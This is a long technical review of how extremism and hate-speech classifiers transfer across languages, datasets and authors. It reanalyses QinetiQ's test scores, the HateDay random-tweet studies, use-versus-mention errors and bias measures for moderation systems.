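| Training language | Tested on English | Tested on French | Tested on Arabic |
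| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 97 | 81 | 60 |
| French | 83 | 95 | 47 |
| Arabic | 57 | 47 | 93 |
| None (prompted) | 87 | 78 | 67 |

A model trained on English labels scored 3 points higher than a prompted model on French but 7 points lower on Arabic. If this held for extremism, an analyst with English labels and Arabic posts would do better to ignore the labels and prompt a model. Training on Urdu or Persian worked better for Arabic than training on English, with scores of 71 and 70, but both scores were still more than 20 points below training on Arabic.

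### Training on clusters of languages

Bokaei and colleagues noticed five groups of languages that transferred well among themselves:

- Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian
- Urdu, Hindi and Bengali
- Indonesian and Malay
- Korean and Chinese
- English, French, Spanish and German

Training one model on a whole language cluster matched or beat single-language training in every case. Scores rose by 6 points for Spanish, 5 for Urdu, Hindi and German, and 2 for French and Arabic. The paper's text gives an average gain of 5.62 points, but the average from the scores in its table is about 3, and the two Gemma models gained between 2 and 2.5.

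Pooling all 14 languages gave much worse results for the smaller collections. Persian and Malay lost 16 points each, Bengali 13, Hindi 12 and Arabic 4, while English, French, Spanish and German gained 2 to 5 points. Bokaei and colleagues then took the same number of posts from each language to stop the large collections from dominating. That cut Hindi's loss to 4 points, but Persian, Malay and Bengali still lost 10 to 15.

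For each language, the researchers also trained a model on the other languages in its cluster and tested it on the one left out. The model trained without Arabic scored 93 on Arabic, 2 points more than the model trained on Arabic. This is hard to reconcile with the single-language tests, in which the Persian-trained Llama model reached only 63 on Arabic. The paper's tables also give different starting scores for Hindi (80 and 85) and Bengali (70 and 79), so the single-language scores are the safer guide for now.

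The results of a competition with 22 languages are less encouraging for regional models. Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues (2026) report in *SemEval-2026 Task 9* on systems for detecting polarised posts, which express hostility between social or political groups. One team concentrated on Bengali, Hindi, Odia and Telugu and finished below tenth place in all four. The strongest teams fine-tuned general models such as Gemma 3, and the best score in a language was often above 0.8. But the two best systems that covered every language ranked tenth or lower in five languages.

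### Why some transfers fail

Bokaei and colleagues compared the transfer scores with three measurable properties of each language pair. Transfer correlated most strongly with similarity between the languages' grammatical and family features (rank correlation 0.46), followed by overlap between the years in which the posts were collected (0.35) and the difference in the size of the collections (−0.19). Similarity leaves much of the variation in transfer unexplained. For example, a model trained on Indonesian scored 79 on Persian, close to the 80 scored by the model trained on Persian, although the languages are unrelated.

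The researchers then read examples of successes and failures. The models recognised explicit hate well across languages. For example, a Persian-trained model recognised a French post that combined a death wish with a racial insult. The models did poorly on allusions, and a Spanish-trained model missed a Chinese post that disparaged women by mentioning an emperor ruined by his consort's family. A Korean-trained model did much better on posts of this kind. Bokaei and colleagues hypothesise that shared culture explains some of the pattern, but they did not measure it.

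In *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*, Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues (2022) had local fact-checkers collect and label 20,297 posts from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. The labels were derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous, the same three used for Mahajan and Rangaswamy's Indian posts. Here too, the BERT models could not generalise from one country to another. One Kenyan post said only that its writers had learned that such horrible things happen in Luo Nyanza. A reader who doesn't know that the Luo are an ethnic group would miss the incitement.

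That failure may have causes other than culture. Maronikolakis and colleagues found that annotators agreed with a kappa of only 0.23, and the models were already weak within a single country. Only 16 of the 4,999 German posts were labelled dangerous, compared with 1,361 of 5,008 in India, so a model trained on the German posts had very few examples of the most serious category to learn from.

The explanations are also hard to separate in the competition. Naseem and colleagues suspect that models lack knowledge of local contexts, because scores were low in German and Italian, which have plenty of online text, as well as in Khmer and Burmese. But unreliable labels could explain the low scores in German and Burmese, where agreement between annotators was lowest, at 0.10 and 0.13, though not in Khmer, where it was highest, at 0.83.

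In all these studies, changing the language also means changing the dataset. Bokaei's English posts come from four platforms and span 2016 to 2023, while the Arabic ones are tweets from 2016 to 2018. de Kock and colleagues point out that models for toxic language often fail to transfer between datasets because the labels and vocabulary differ. Differences between datasets probably explain some of the apparent difficulty of transfer between languages.

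### What may not carry over to extremism

Most of the 14 collections define hate speech in similar terms, as an attack on people for traits such as religion or ethnicity. Extremism has no such common definition. Under QinetiQ's definition, a calm argument against elections is extremist even if it insults no one and targets no group. If allusive hate transfers badly, such statements should transfer even worse. The political setting also matters, since calling for a state religion means opposing the constitution in some countries and defending it in others.

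In COUNTER, ideology also changes with the language, so a classifier moved from the mostly far-right English posts to the mostly jihadist Arabic ones would have to handle a change in both. QinetiQ's classifier might be less vulnerable to the change in ideology because the English extremists in its data include Islamists.

Extremism detection could transfer between languages more easily than hate speech detection in one respect, because hate speech is often about local groups, while jihadist organisations address followers in several languages with much the same message. QinetiQ, for example, was able to combine bin Laden's English quotes with translated Arabic ones. Explicit calls to kill and references to famous attacks should also carry over between languages, so the terrorist label is a better candidate for transfer than the extremist one.

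## What the test scores do and do not show

All of QinetiQ's scores come from unseen quotes in the same collection as the classifier's training data, but an analyst needs to know how well it would label statements by new people in new places. The published counts allow several rough checks on how far the scores answer that question, although QinetiQ's papers don't include these calculations.

### Twenty-eight terrorist quotes

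The classifier's 97% recall on terrorist quotes in English comes from 28 examples, of which it caught about 27. That is 96.4%, but averaging recall over ten folds, each with two or three terrorist quotes, can give 96.7%. Lane and colleagues give no margin of error. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions in small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 99%. A classifier that caught only 85% of such quotes in the long run would still do this well in about one test in sixteen.

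The extremism result is less uncertain because it is based on more quotes. A recall of 81% means about 105 of 130 quotes were detected, and the Wilson interval runs from 73% to 87%. This overlaps with the interval for terrorist quotes, so the evidence that terrorist quotes are easier to detect is weaker than the gap between 97% and 81% suggests.

Recall also doesn't count false alarms. The terrorism classifier raised about 27 correct alerts and 41 false ones, so its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, was about 40%. At the threshold that catches all 28 terrorist quotes, it would raise about 81 false alarms, and precision would fall to 26%. About one quote in 30 in this collection is terrorist, far more than in ordinary online text, so precision would be even lower in actual use.

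### The same speakers in training and testing

The intervals above assume that each quote is independent evidence, but QinetiQ's published proportions imply that the five speakers classed as terrorists supplied 27 of the 28 terrorist quotes.

Lane and colleagues describe dividing quotes, not speakers, into the ten parts for cross-validation. If they did this at random, nearly every terrorist quote in a test part had others by the same speaker in the training data. For a speaker with five terrorist quotes, the chance that all five landed in the same part is about 1 in 10,000. The classifier could therefore have learned what Osama bin Laden talks about and how his translators phrase it, and used that to recognise his other quotes.

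The proportions also allow an estimate of how far this could go. They fit a total of 109 quotes by the five terrorists, including 24 centrist and 58 extremist ones. Consider a program that knows nothing about terrorism but recognises these five speakers and flags everything they say:

| | Terrorist quotes caught | Other quotes flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QinetiQ's terrorism classifier | about 27 of 28 | about 41 of 811 | 40% |
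| Program that recognises the five speakers | 27 of 28 | 82 of 811 | 25% |

QinetiQ's classifier raised half as many false alarms, so it must also have learned something about the content of the quotes. The comparison is less favourable for extremism. A program that flagged everything by the nine terrorist and extremist speakers would catch roughly nine in ten extremist quotes, compared with the classifier's 81%, and would wrongly flag about 15% of the centrist ones. Speaker recognition alone could therefore account for much of the extremism score, though the results do not prove that it does.

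Recognising a speaker can be useful. *You Are What You Tweet* (2020), a study of hate speech detection, builds profiles of users from their past tweets and treats this history as useful information. It criticises only tests in which that history gets into the training data by accident, because such tests favour users who appear on both sides of the split. For a system that follows people already under investigation, some of this knowledge would be legitimate. But QinetiQ also wants to spot people whom nobody is watching yet, and the classifier will have no earlier quotes by them.

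The remedy is to put all of a speaker's quotes in either the training set or the test set, so that the classifier is tested only on people whose quotes it has not seen. On QinetiQ's English data, this would mean training without one terrorist, testing on that person's quotes, and repeating the process for the other four. The score would be lower, and it would be less certain because there would be only five independent cases. Even if the classifier recognised all five terrorists, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of terrorists it could recognise would run from 57% to 100%.

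### How far scores fall with new authors

The clearest evidence on this comes from research on hate speech. Before running the transfer tests on English, Spanish and Italian tweets, Arango, Pérez and Poblete examined two models with published F1 scores of 93% and 94%. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019) reports that both scores were partly due to mistakes in testing. One model used word vectors learned from all the labelled tweets, including the test tweets. The other model's developers had tripled the hateful tweets before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test sets.

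Correcting these mistakes lowered the scores by 15 to 20 points. A larger problem was that both models used a popular collection in which two people had written 65% of the hateful tweets. One wrote 44% of the sexist tweets and the other wrote 96% of the racist ones. Arango and colleagues calculated that a program that recognised only these two users would have an F1 of 87%.

They then split the tweets so that no user appeared in both the training and test data, and tested the models on a separate collection from a 2019 competition on detecting hate speech against immigrants and women. The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100.

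| Test | Badjatiya's model | Agrawal and Awekar's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original method | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Mistakes corrected | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| Mistakes corrected, no shared users | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Trained on the whole collection, tested on the 2019 competition | 47.5 | 47.2 |

When no user appeared in both the training and test data, the first model caught 15% of the hateful tweets and the second 3.5%. These figures are extreme partly because the researchers kept at least 85% of each class for training, which meant the two prolific users were always in the training set. The models therefore had to learn racism almost entirely from one person and then recognise it in others.

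Training on a broader range of authors recovered much of the lost performance. Arango and colleagues allowed each user at most 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from another collection. The new training set had 7,006 tweets, less than half the original number, but the two models now scored 78.4 and 75.8 on users they had not seen. Their scores on the 2019 competition data rose less, to 51.6 and 54.1. Testing on unseen authors therefore solves only part of the problem, because a new collection also has different topics and labelling rules.

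QinetiQ's English data fall between the two training sets, since nine people supplied nearly all the extreme quotes, which is better than two but still few. QinetiQ also took its vectors from an encoder that Google had already trained, so the labelled test quotes could not have shaped them as they did in the first model. The word-count experiments used up-sampling but show no sign of the second mistake. The classifier often missed the rare classes, which would be surprising if it had already seen copies of the test quotes. The drop for new speakers could therefore be much smaller than in the table, but only a test could show how large it is.

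### Telling a parliament from the news

In the Arabic data, the Iraqi parliament supplied 1,995 of the 2,176 centrist quotes and none of the extreme ones. Lane and colleagues published enough figures to calculate the score of a rule that passes every parliamentary quote and flags all the others.

For the terrorism task, the rule would flag all 319 quotes from news sites and the Jihadology archive. It would catch all 21 terrorist quotes and pass 1,995 of the other 2,293, or 87%. For separating extremist from centrist quotes, it would catch all 117 extremist quotes and pass 92% of the centrist ones.

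| Balanced accuracy on Arabic quotes | Rule that recognises parliament | QinetiQ's classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terrorist or not | 93.5% | 93% |
| Extremist or centrist | 95.8% | 95% |
| All three labels | 63.9% | 76% |

The rule matches the classifier on both yes/no tasks, even though only 7% of the rule's terrorism alerts would be right. QinetiQ's classifier may have reached similar scores by judging the content instead, but the scores don't show whether it did.

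The three-way result is more encouraging. The rule can't distinguish extremist quotes from terrorist ones, so it gives them all the same label, and the classifier beats it by 12 points. The classifier must have picked up some difference within the smaller sources. That might still be a difference in topic, since the Jihadology quotes all respond to bin Laden's death.

A better test would use only the 319 quotes from outside parliament, which include 181 centrist ones. The classifier would then have to separate extreme from ordinary statements within the same kinds of source. The same check matters for the English quotes. They all come from one website, but the centrist ones are mostly about British politics, which hardly features in the terrorist ones.

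### From one collection to another

Lane and colleagues tested a map on a different collection only once, when they applied the Brexit map learned from Wikiquote to House of Commons speeches. The attitudes in the speeches overlapped heavily on that map, even though both collections were in English, dealt with the same political question, used the same labels and came largely from politicians. When the team fitted a separate map to each collection, the attitudes separated reasonably well.

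The overlap doesn't show how much accuracy would fall, because the team compared maps and did not test a Wikiquote-trained classifier on the speeches. A two-dimensional map also discards most of the 512 numbers in each vector, and a classifier that used more of them might have done better. Still, moving from Wikiquote to anonymous Telegram posts would be a much bigger change than moving to parliamentary speeches. Text length could also matter, since Lane and colleagues noted in the English study that long passages can be hard to classify.

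Researchers can measure some of these differences before they run a classifier. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) proposes ways to split hate speech datasets into training and test sets that make the test harder, then examines how the two sets differ. One measure is the word overlap between each test post and the training post that shares the most words with it, averaged over all test posts. Others compare the post lengths, source platforms, keywords and target groups in the two sets. Such figures would have shown how much QinetiQ's test quotes resembled its training quotes.

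### HateDay: a random day on Twitter

The most direct way to find out how a classifier would perform in use is to label a random sample of what people post. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this for hate speech in *HATEDAY*. They started with all 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, each collected about ten minutes after it appeared. After removing retweets, they drew 20,000 tweets at random in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and from each of four countries where English dominates Twitter (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States), for a total of 240,000.

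Three annotators for each language or country labeled the tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. Offensive tweets contain insults or swearing but don't attack anyone for belonging to a group. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, but most tweets are plainly neutral and therefore easy to agree on. On average, only 0.7% were hateful, from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

Tonneau and colleagues tested up to five of the most downloaded open classifiers for each language or country. They also tested Perspective, Google's commercial system for detecting toxic text, and two language models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, which they prompted without labelled examples. They scored each system by average precision, the area under a curve of precision against recall at every threshold. Ranking tweets at random would score about 0.7%, the share of tweets in these data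 that are hateful, and a perfect ranking would score 100%.

Average precision on the random tweets was 9.4%, averaged over all systems and places. The same systems scored 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences written to probe particular weaknesses.

Part of the drop in average precision occurs because academic collections contain a much larger share of hateful posts than a random sample does. A larger share raises average precision even if a system ranks the posts equally well, so this measure alone can't separate the effect from poorer ranking. The cause matters little to someone who has to read the alerts, because more of them are false either way.

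The next table gives the scores of the best system for each language on the random tweets, and the score of the same system on academic datasets.

| Language | Best system | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | Perspective | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | Perspective | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| German | Open classifier | 64.3% | 19.3% |
| Portuguese | Perspective | 30.9% | 14.5% |
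| Indonesian | Perspective | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| Arabic | Perspective | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| English | Perspective | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| Turkish | Perspective | 31.4% | 6.5% |

The best systems averaged 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. The overall average of 9.4% is lower than most of the scores in the table because it also counts the weaker systems. English did no better than Arabic, despite having the most labelled data, while the French score hardly dropped. A good score on an academic dataset was therefore a poor guide to which languages would keep their scores. Turkish is a special case because Perspective doesn't officially support it.

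The prompted language models did worse than the trained classifiers in almost every comparison. The researchers used small models and a single prompt, so this result is weak evidence about larger models.

### Why performance was low

No system had both precision and recall above 50% at any threshold, in any language or country. The best F1 was 47%, for India. Offensive tweets were the main source of false alarms, because they use much of the same vocabulary as hateful ones and are from 2.5 times (French) to 19 times (Portuguese) as common.

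Tonneau and colleagues also compared the groups that academic datasets concentrate on with the groups attacked in the random tweets. Political hate made up as much as 66% of hateful tweets in German, and in two-thirds of the languages and countries it was much more common than in the academic datasets. Religious hate was less common in the tweets than the research would suggest.

The closer the match between the two, the better the best system performed, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 languages and countries. The amount of labelled data had no statistically significant correlation with performance. Twelve cases are too few to establish a cause, and the researchers used a survey of published datasets, not the systems' actual training data, to infer what the systems had learned. But the finding is consistent with Arango's experiments, where half as much data with a better mix of authors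 produced a better classifier. For extremism, it suggests that adding new speakers and subjects would help more than collecting more quotes from the same few people.

HateDay's random samples of 20,000 tweets each contain few hateful ones. The largest number is 430, for India. The Kenyan sample has only 31, so its scores are based on about as many examples as QinetiQ's 97%. The data cover only text from one platform on one day, and the researchers had no access to platforms' private systems, which may perform better.

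### What human reviewers would have to read

Tonneau and colleagues concluded that the public systems make too many mistakes to remove posts automatically. They calculated that if a system ranked the tweets and reviewers worked down from the top, reviewers would have to read at least 10% of everything posted to catch more than 80% of hateful tweets. That is about 19,300 tweets a day for Kenya and 5.1 million for English. If reviewers read only 1%, they would find 20% to 40% of the hateful tweets in most places.

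How much hate a reader would find depends greatly on the ranking. Reading the top-ranked 10% of tweets would find only 40% of the hate in Turkish, but 70% to 90% in most other languages and countries.

### Newer models on the same day's tweets

The same group repeated the exercise with a larger sample of 540,000 tweets from that day and a newer language model. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, from April 2026, compares open classifiers and Perspective with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, prompted without labelled examples. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but most of the tweets it flagged were not hateful. No threshold on any of the classifiers gave both high precision and high recall. Performance was again worst in the non-European languages, and it was worse in English than in several other European languages.

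GPT-5.1 is the newest model in this comparison. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better. However, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* reports that its annotators agreed only moderately on where hate begins, so some of the supposed errors are disputes about the label. No model can remove that limit.

The classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. Hateful tweets made up 0.29% of the sample, a lower share than in HateDay. A reviewer who read the top 3.2% would therefore still find only about one hateful tweet in every 22, though that is far more than the one in 345 in a random selection.

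The researchers also simulated a moderation team that reviewed the highest-ranked tweets first, giving priority to those with the most likes and replies. About 1,000 moderators would have prevented most engagement with hateful tweets in German. Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many for a similar result, because it has more tweets and worse classifiers.

For extremist text, the closest equivalent is Nikolaev and Mattheis's search of 200,000 random documents, which could not measure recall. A labelled random sample like HateDay could, but it would be expensive. In the 2026 study, 0.025% of tweets were violent hate speech. If terrorist statements were equally common, 20,000 random posts would contain about five of them. Annotators would have to label about 112,000 posts to find 28, the number QinetiQ's 97% is based on.

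## Which harmless statements are flagged and which extreme ones are missed

Classifiers are more likely to wrongly flag statements by people who write about extremism or use religious vocabulary, and more likely to miss extreme statements that imply hostility or use coded language. Overall error rates don't show these differences.

### Mentioning extremism without endorsing it

Philosophers of language distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who posts "Attack the station" uses the words to call for violence, while a journalist who writes "The group told its followers to attack the station" only mentions them. News reports, court documents and condemnations of terrorism contain many such mentions.

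Text vectors tend to blur this distinction because they reflect a statement's topic more strongly than its attitude. QinetiQ's classifier, for example, was far better at recognising quotes about Brexit than at telling which side the speaker was on. Both sentences about the station concern an attack, so an encoder will probably give them similar vectors. An SVM may then flag the journalist's sentence too, unless the training data include harmless statements with even more similar vectors.

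QinetiQ's campaigners against violence provide harmless statements of this kind. These statements can help only if the encoder gives them vectors noticeably different from those of the propaganda they oppose, and the tests of small wording changes found that encoders often fail to do this. Because the campaigners talk about Islamist violence, their statements also do little to stop a detector from flagging an anti-racist who repeats a neo-Nazi slogan to attack it.

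When a newspaper quotes a paragraph from a manifesto verbatim, the paragraph has the same vector as the original and gets the same label. No training data can fix this, because the classifier would need the surrounding text or the publisher's identity as input to tell the two apart.

### Propaganda and reports about propaganda

In *Natural Language Understanding and Multimodal Discourse Analysis for Interpreting Extremist Communications* (2018), Wignell, Chai and colleagues compared 20 articles from *Dabiq* and *Rumiyah*, the English-language magazines of Islamic State, with 20 web pages. Each page had reused the main image from one of the articles, usually in a news report or critical commentary. They ran all 40 texts through a general IBM tool that identifies topics, keywords, emotions and sentiment.

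The tool assigned the topic "Islam" to 19 of the 20 propaganda articles and 16 of the 20 reports and commentaries. It rated nearly all 40 texts as negative, and 13 of the reports and commentaries were more negative than the matching propaganda. The propaganda criticized Islamic State's enemies and the other texts criticized Islamic State, but the overall score did not show whom a text criticized. One of the few texts with a positive score was an Islamic State guide to carrying out a vehicle attack.

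Wignell and colleagues concluded that no one or two features could separate the Islamic State magazines from the comparison texts, though a combination might. The magazines used many Arabic religious terms and insults that the other texts lacked, and the researchers suggested training software to recognise them. This could distinguish the magazines from newspapers, but the comparison texts contained no ordinary Muslim religious writing, so the study can't show whether the software could also distinguish propaganda from a sermon.

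### Counter-speech

People who argue against hateful posts often repeat the words they object to. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested how classifiers handle these replies in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, using pairs of a hateful statement and an expert's reply, and similar pairs about vaccine misinformation. The longest run of words shared by a reply and the original averaged between three and four words.

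| System | Replies wrongly flagged as hate | Hateful statements missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perspective, identity attack score | 21% | 33% |
| RoBERTa hate speech classifier | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether a text used hateful language or only mentioned it, it wrongly classified 20% of the replies as using it. Across hate speech and misinformation, it flagged as harmful 16% of the replies it had misjudged in this way, compared with 5% of the others. It was also more likely to flag replies that contained quotation marks (29% against 7% for hate speech). Few replies had them, so the hate speech gap narrowly missed statistical significance, but the misinformation gap was significant.

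A better prompt removed most of the false flags. Gligorić and colleagues explained the distinction to GPT-4, gave it examples and told it to reason step by step. The share of replies it wrongly flagged as hate fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. An SVM on fixed vectors can't be given such instructions. The language models tested are now old, and newer ones may need less guidance.

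Platforms have made the same mistake with posts about terrorism. In a report on internal Facebook documents, Israel Hayom (2021) wrote that criticism, satire and simple mentions of listed groups were grounds for removal. One document read, "We were incorrectly enforcing counterterrorism content in Arabic." Clio and the Contemporary's *From Counterterrorism to Content Moderation* (2026) cites a more recent case from the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh. Meta, Facebook's owner, removed a radio station's post reporting that Hamas's military wing had claimed responsibility for shelling Israeli towns. Such cases can result from a platform's rules or human reviewers as well as its classifiers, so they don't measure classifier error.

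### What models flagged in 200,000 random documents

Nikolaev and Mattheis's search of the Dolma sample is the best recent evidence on false alarms in extremism detection itself. Each of their four models judged every document under the UK, Berger and Schmid definitions separately, then under one prompt containing all three. GPT-4o mini checked the flagged documents with the combined prompt. The table shows how many documents each model flagged and, in brackets, how many of those GPT-4o mini confirmed.

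| Model | UK | Berger | Schmid | Combined prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 587 (225) | 1,356 (286) | 1,058 (241) | 1,262 (280) |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 519 (221) | 373 (189) | 680 (233) | 986 (274) |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 315 (195) | 367 (208) | 329 (193) | 526 (241) |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 195 (150) | 301 (176) | 205 (157) | 390 (217) |

The combined prompt was a consistency check. A document that meets any one definition also meets the combination, so the combined prompt should flag at least as many documents as any single definition. Llama failed this check because it flagged more documents under Berger's definition than under the combined prompt.

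The newer models, which flagged far fewer documents, also missed more. Under the UK definition, GPT-4o mini confirmed 225 of the documents Llama flagged but only 150 of those Gemma flagged, so Gemma must have missed at least 75 documents that GPT-4o mini confirmed.

The next table shows the content of the 30 documents that Mattheis read, all of which Gemma and GPT-4o mini had both accepted.

| Content of the document | UK | Berger | Schmid | Total |
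| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremist | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Hate speech without an extremist narrative | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| News about extremism or terrorism | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Partisan or violent, but not extremist | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Foreign politics, context unknown | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Makes extreme ideas seem normal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Five of the 30 documents mentioned extremism without supporting it. Four were news, and the fifth argued against extremism and polarisation. Two models had accepted all five as extremist, so adding a second model does not reliably prevent this error. The models may share the same weakness.

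The four documents about foreign politics contained angry, partisan language about local disputes outside Europe and the English-speaking world. Mattheis could not tell whether they were extremist without knowing more about the disputes. Analysts who screen posts from unfamiliar countries will often have the same difficulty.

A document's source can also change its meaning. The extremist and hateful documents each came from a different website, one of which is an investigative archive of leaked chats from extremist groups. The chats are extremist, but the archive publishes them as evidence. The models had instructions to ignore the source, so they could not take this into account.

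Nine of the ten extremist documents were right-wing and one was left-wing. None was jihadist, perhaps because platforms remove jihadist material more strictly, or because of which websites Dolma covers. The test therefore gives little evidence about errors on jihadist material, which makes up much of QinetiQ's data.

Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that about 100 of the 200,000 documents, or 1 in 2,000, contain extremist content or hate speech. They assumed that about half of the documents accepted by both models were correctly flagged, in line with the 16 of 30 that Mattheis confirmed. If only the ten extremist documents count, the estimate falls to about 72, or 1 in 2,800. The sample is small and only one person judged it. The 95% Wilson interval for the extremist share runs from 19% to 51%.

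### Words that raise the score by themselves

Some words make a classifier more likely to flag a statement, whatever the writer says with them. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including Perspective and services from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. In one experiment, they replaced only the name of a minority group in a sentence with that of a dominant group. An unbiased service would give both versions the same score.

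Most minority terms raised the hate score, and terms for gay people and other sexual minorities raised it most. Amazon's service also gave higher scores to harmless sentences that mentioned Muslims or Jews, while OpenAI's showed the least bias overall. In a separate test on 400 sentences about Jews, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385.

The likely cause is the training data. In one public dataset, 85% of the sentences containing neutral terms for minorities were labelled as hate, so a classifier trained on it could learn to treat the terms as evidence of hate. The same could happen with religious vocabulary in extremism data. The campaigners against terrorism in QinetiQ's data reduce this risk for Muslims, but ordinary believers talk about many things that these campaigners do not.

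Hartmann and colleagues also read a sample of 928 false alarms. Depending on the service, 22% to 53% were neutral statements that named or described a group, 6% to 9% were counter-speech, and 1% to 7% were in dialect. They judged 2% to 13% to be hateful and therefore mislabelled in the dataset.

The Arabic word "shaheed" has several uses and is often translated as "martyr". Meta used to remove posts that applied it to people it had listed as dangerous. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, recommended ending this blanket ban and judging the word in context. The board pointed out in *Meta Must Loosen Restriction on Online Speech in Arabic-speaking and Muslim Communities* that the word is also common in other languages spoken by Muslims, and that the ban could lead to the removal of posts about dead relatives.

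Errors can also affect some languages more than others. According to a summary by the digital rights group SMEX, a review that Meta commissioned from the consultancy BSR found that Meta had wrongly restricted Arabic posts in May 2021 and had treated Arabic and Hebrew content differently.

QinetiQ's Arabic scores can't show whether its classifier has similar problems, because its quotes come mostly from parliament and the news, which largely use formal Arabic, while ordinary users often write in dialect. Research on extremism has also concentrated on Muslims. *Down the Rabbit Hole* (Govers, Feldman and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier review in which 64% of studies dealt only with jihadism.

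### Measuring differences between groups

Researchers use two main measures to compare how a classifier treats different groups. Both are based on the favourable decision, which in extremism detection means classifying a post as harmless.

**Demographic parity** requires the classifier to pass the same share of posts from every group. The demographic parity difference is the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest shares:

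highest P(passed | group) − lowest P(passed | group)

**Equalised odds** takes the true labels into account. The classifier must pass the same share of harmless posts from every group, and also the same share of harmful posts. The equalised odds difference is whichever of these two gaps is larger:

- highest P(passed | group, harmless) − lowest P(passed | group, harmless)
- highest P(passed | group, harmful) − lowest P(passed | group, harmful)

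For both the demographic parity difference and the equalised odds difference, 0 means equal treatment and 1 is the largest possible gap. Suppose that groups A and B each write 100 posts, and that 80 of A's and 50 of B's are harmless. A classifier that made no mistakes would pass exactly those posts, so its equalised odds difference would be 0, but its demographic parity difference would be 0.30. If the classifier also flagged 10 of B's harmless posts, it would pass all of A's harmless posts but only 80% of B's. The equalised odds difference would then be 0.20, and the demographic parity difference would rise to 0.40.

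Equalised odds is a better guide to unfair errors than demographic parity when groups differ in how often they post extreme content. Demographic parity is still useful because it shows which groups will face the most scrutiny.

### COUNTER's synthetic authors

Most posts in COUNTER have no reliable information about who wrote them, so Riabi and colleagues generated posts from invented people. They wrote profiles with attributes such as age, gender, ethnicity, religion, job and political views, and created variations by changing a few attributes at a time. A language model without safety restrictions wrote posts in the style of each profile, and the two linguists who had relabelled COUNTER labelled them. The researchers then tested their XLM-T classifier on these posts in English and French, counting "no call for action" as the favourable decision.

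| Attribute | English, demographic parity | English, equalised odds | French, demographic parity | French, equalised odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethnicity | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Nationality | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Place of living | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Religion | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Job | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Age | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
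| Political view | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Gender | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

An equalised odds difference of 0.57 for religion means that the classifier passed harmless posts or missed calls for action 57 percentage points more often for one religious group than for another. The figure doesn't show which of these happened or which groups were involved.

The measures exaggerate some differences. They compare only the two most extreme groups, so an attribute with many values, such as job, has more chances to produce a large gap than gender, which had two values in this test. One error can also considerably change the rate of a group with few harmless posts.

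XLM-T had the highest overall scores of the three models that Riabi and colleagues tested, but its performance in English also varied the most between groups. They suggest that its extra training on tweets made it more sensitive to polarised language.

Synthetic posts are a weak substitute for real ones. The linguists noticed that the generated posts sometimes relied heavily on stereotypical keywords and that the language model hardly varied its style by age. The test may therefore partly measure how the classifier reacts to these stereotypes. Some profiles were also implausible, and one printed example combines Ashkenazi Jewish ethnicity with support for the Ku Klux Klan. One possible value for the religion attribute was "Islam (Jihadism)", which mixes a faith with an extremist movement.

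The linguists agreed only moderately on how to label the generated posts, so some of the classifier's apparent errors may come from disputed labels. The results are a good reason to test real systems for such gaps, but they do not show how large the gaps would be in practice. Riabi and colleagues did not run this test in Arabic.

### Coded language

Extremist groups develop vocabularies that outsiders don't understand. de Kock and colleagues tested whether language models could recognise and explain words from the forums Incels and Stormfront. Researchers who specialise in these communities had judged 3,050 candidate words from each forum and accepted 1,401 as insider language for Incels and 399 for Stormfront.

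Seven prompted models then made the same judgements. The best, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. These two scores are not directly comparable, because insider words were much rarer in the Stormfront list. Labelling every word as insider language would score 63% for Incels but only 23% for Stormfront, so Llama improved on this simple rule far more for Stormfront.

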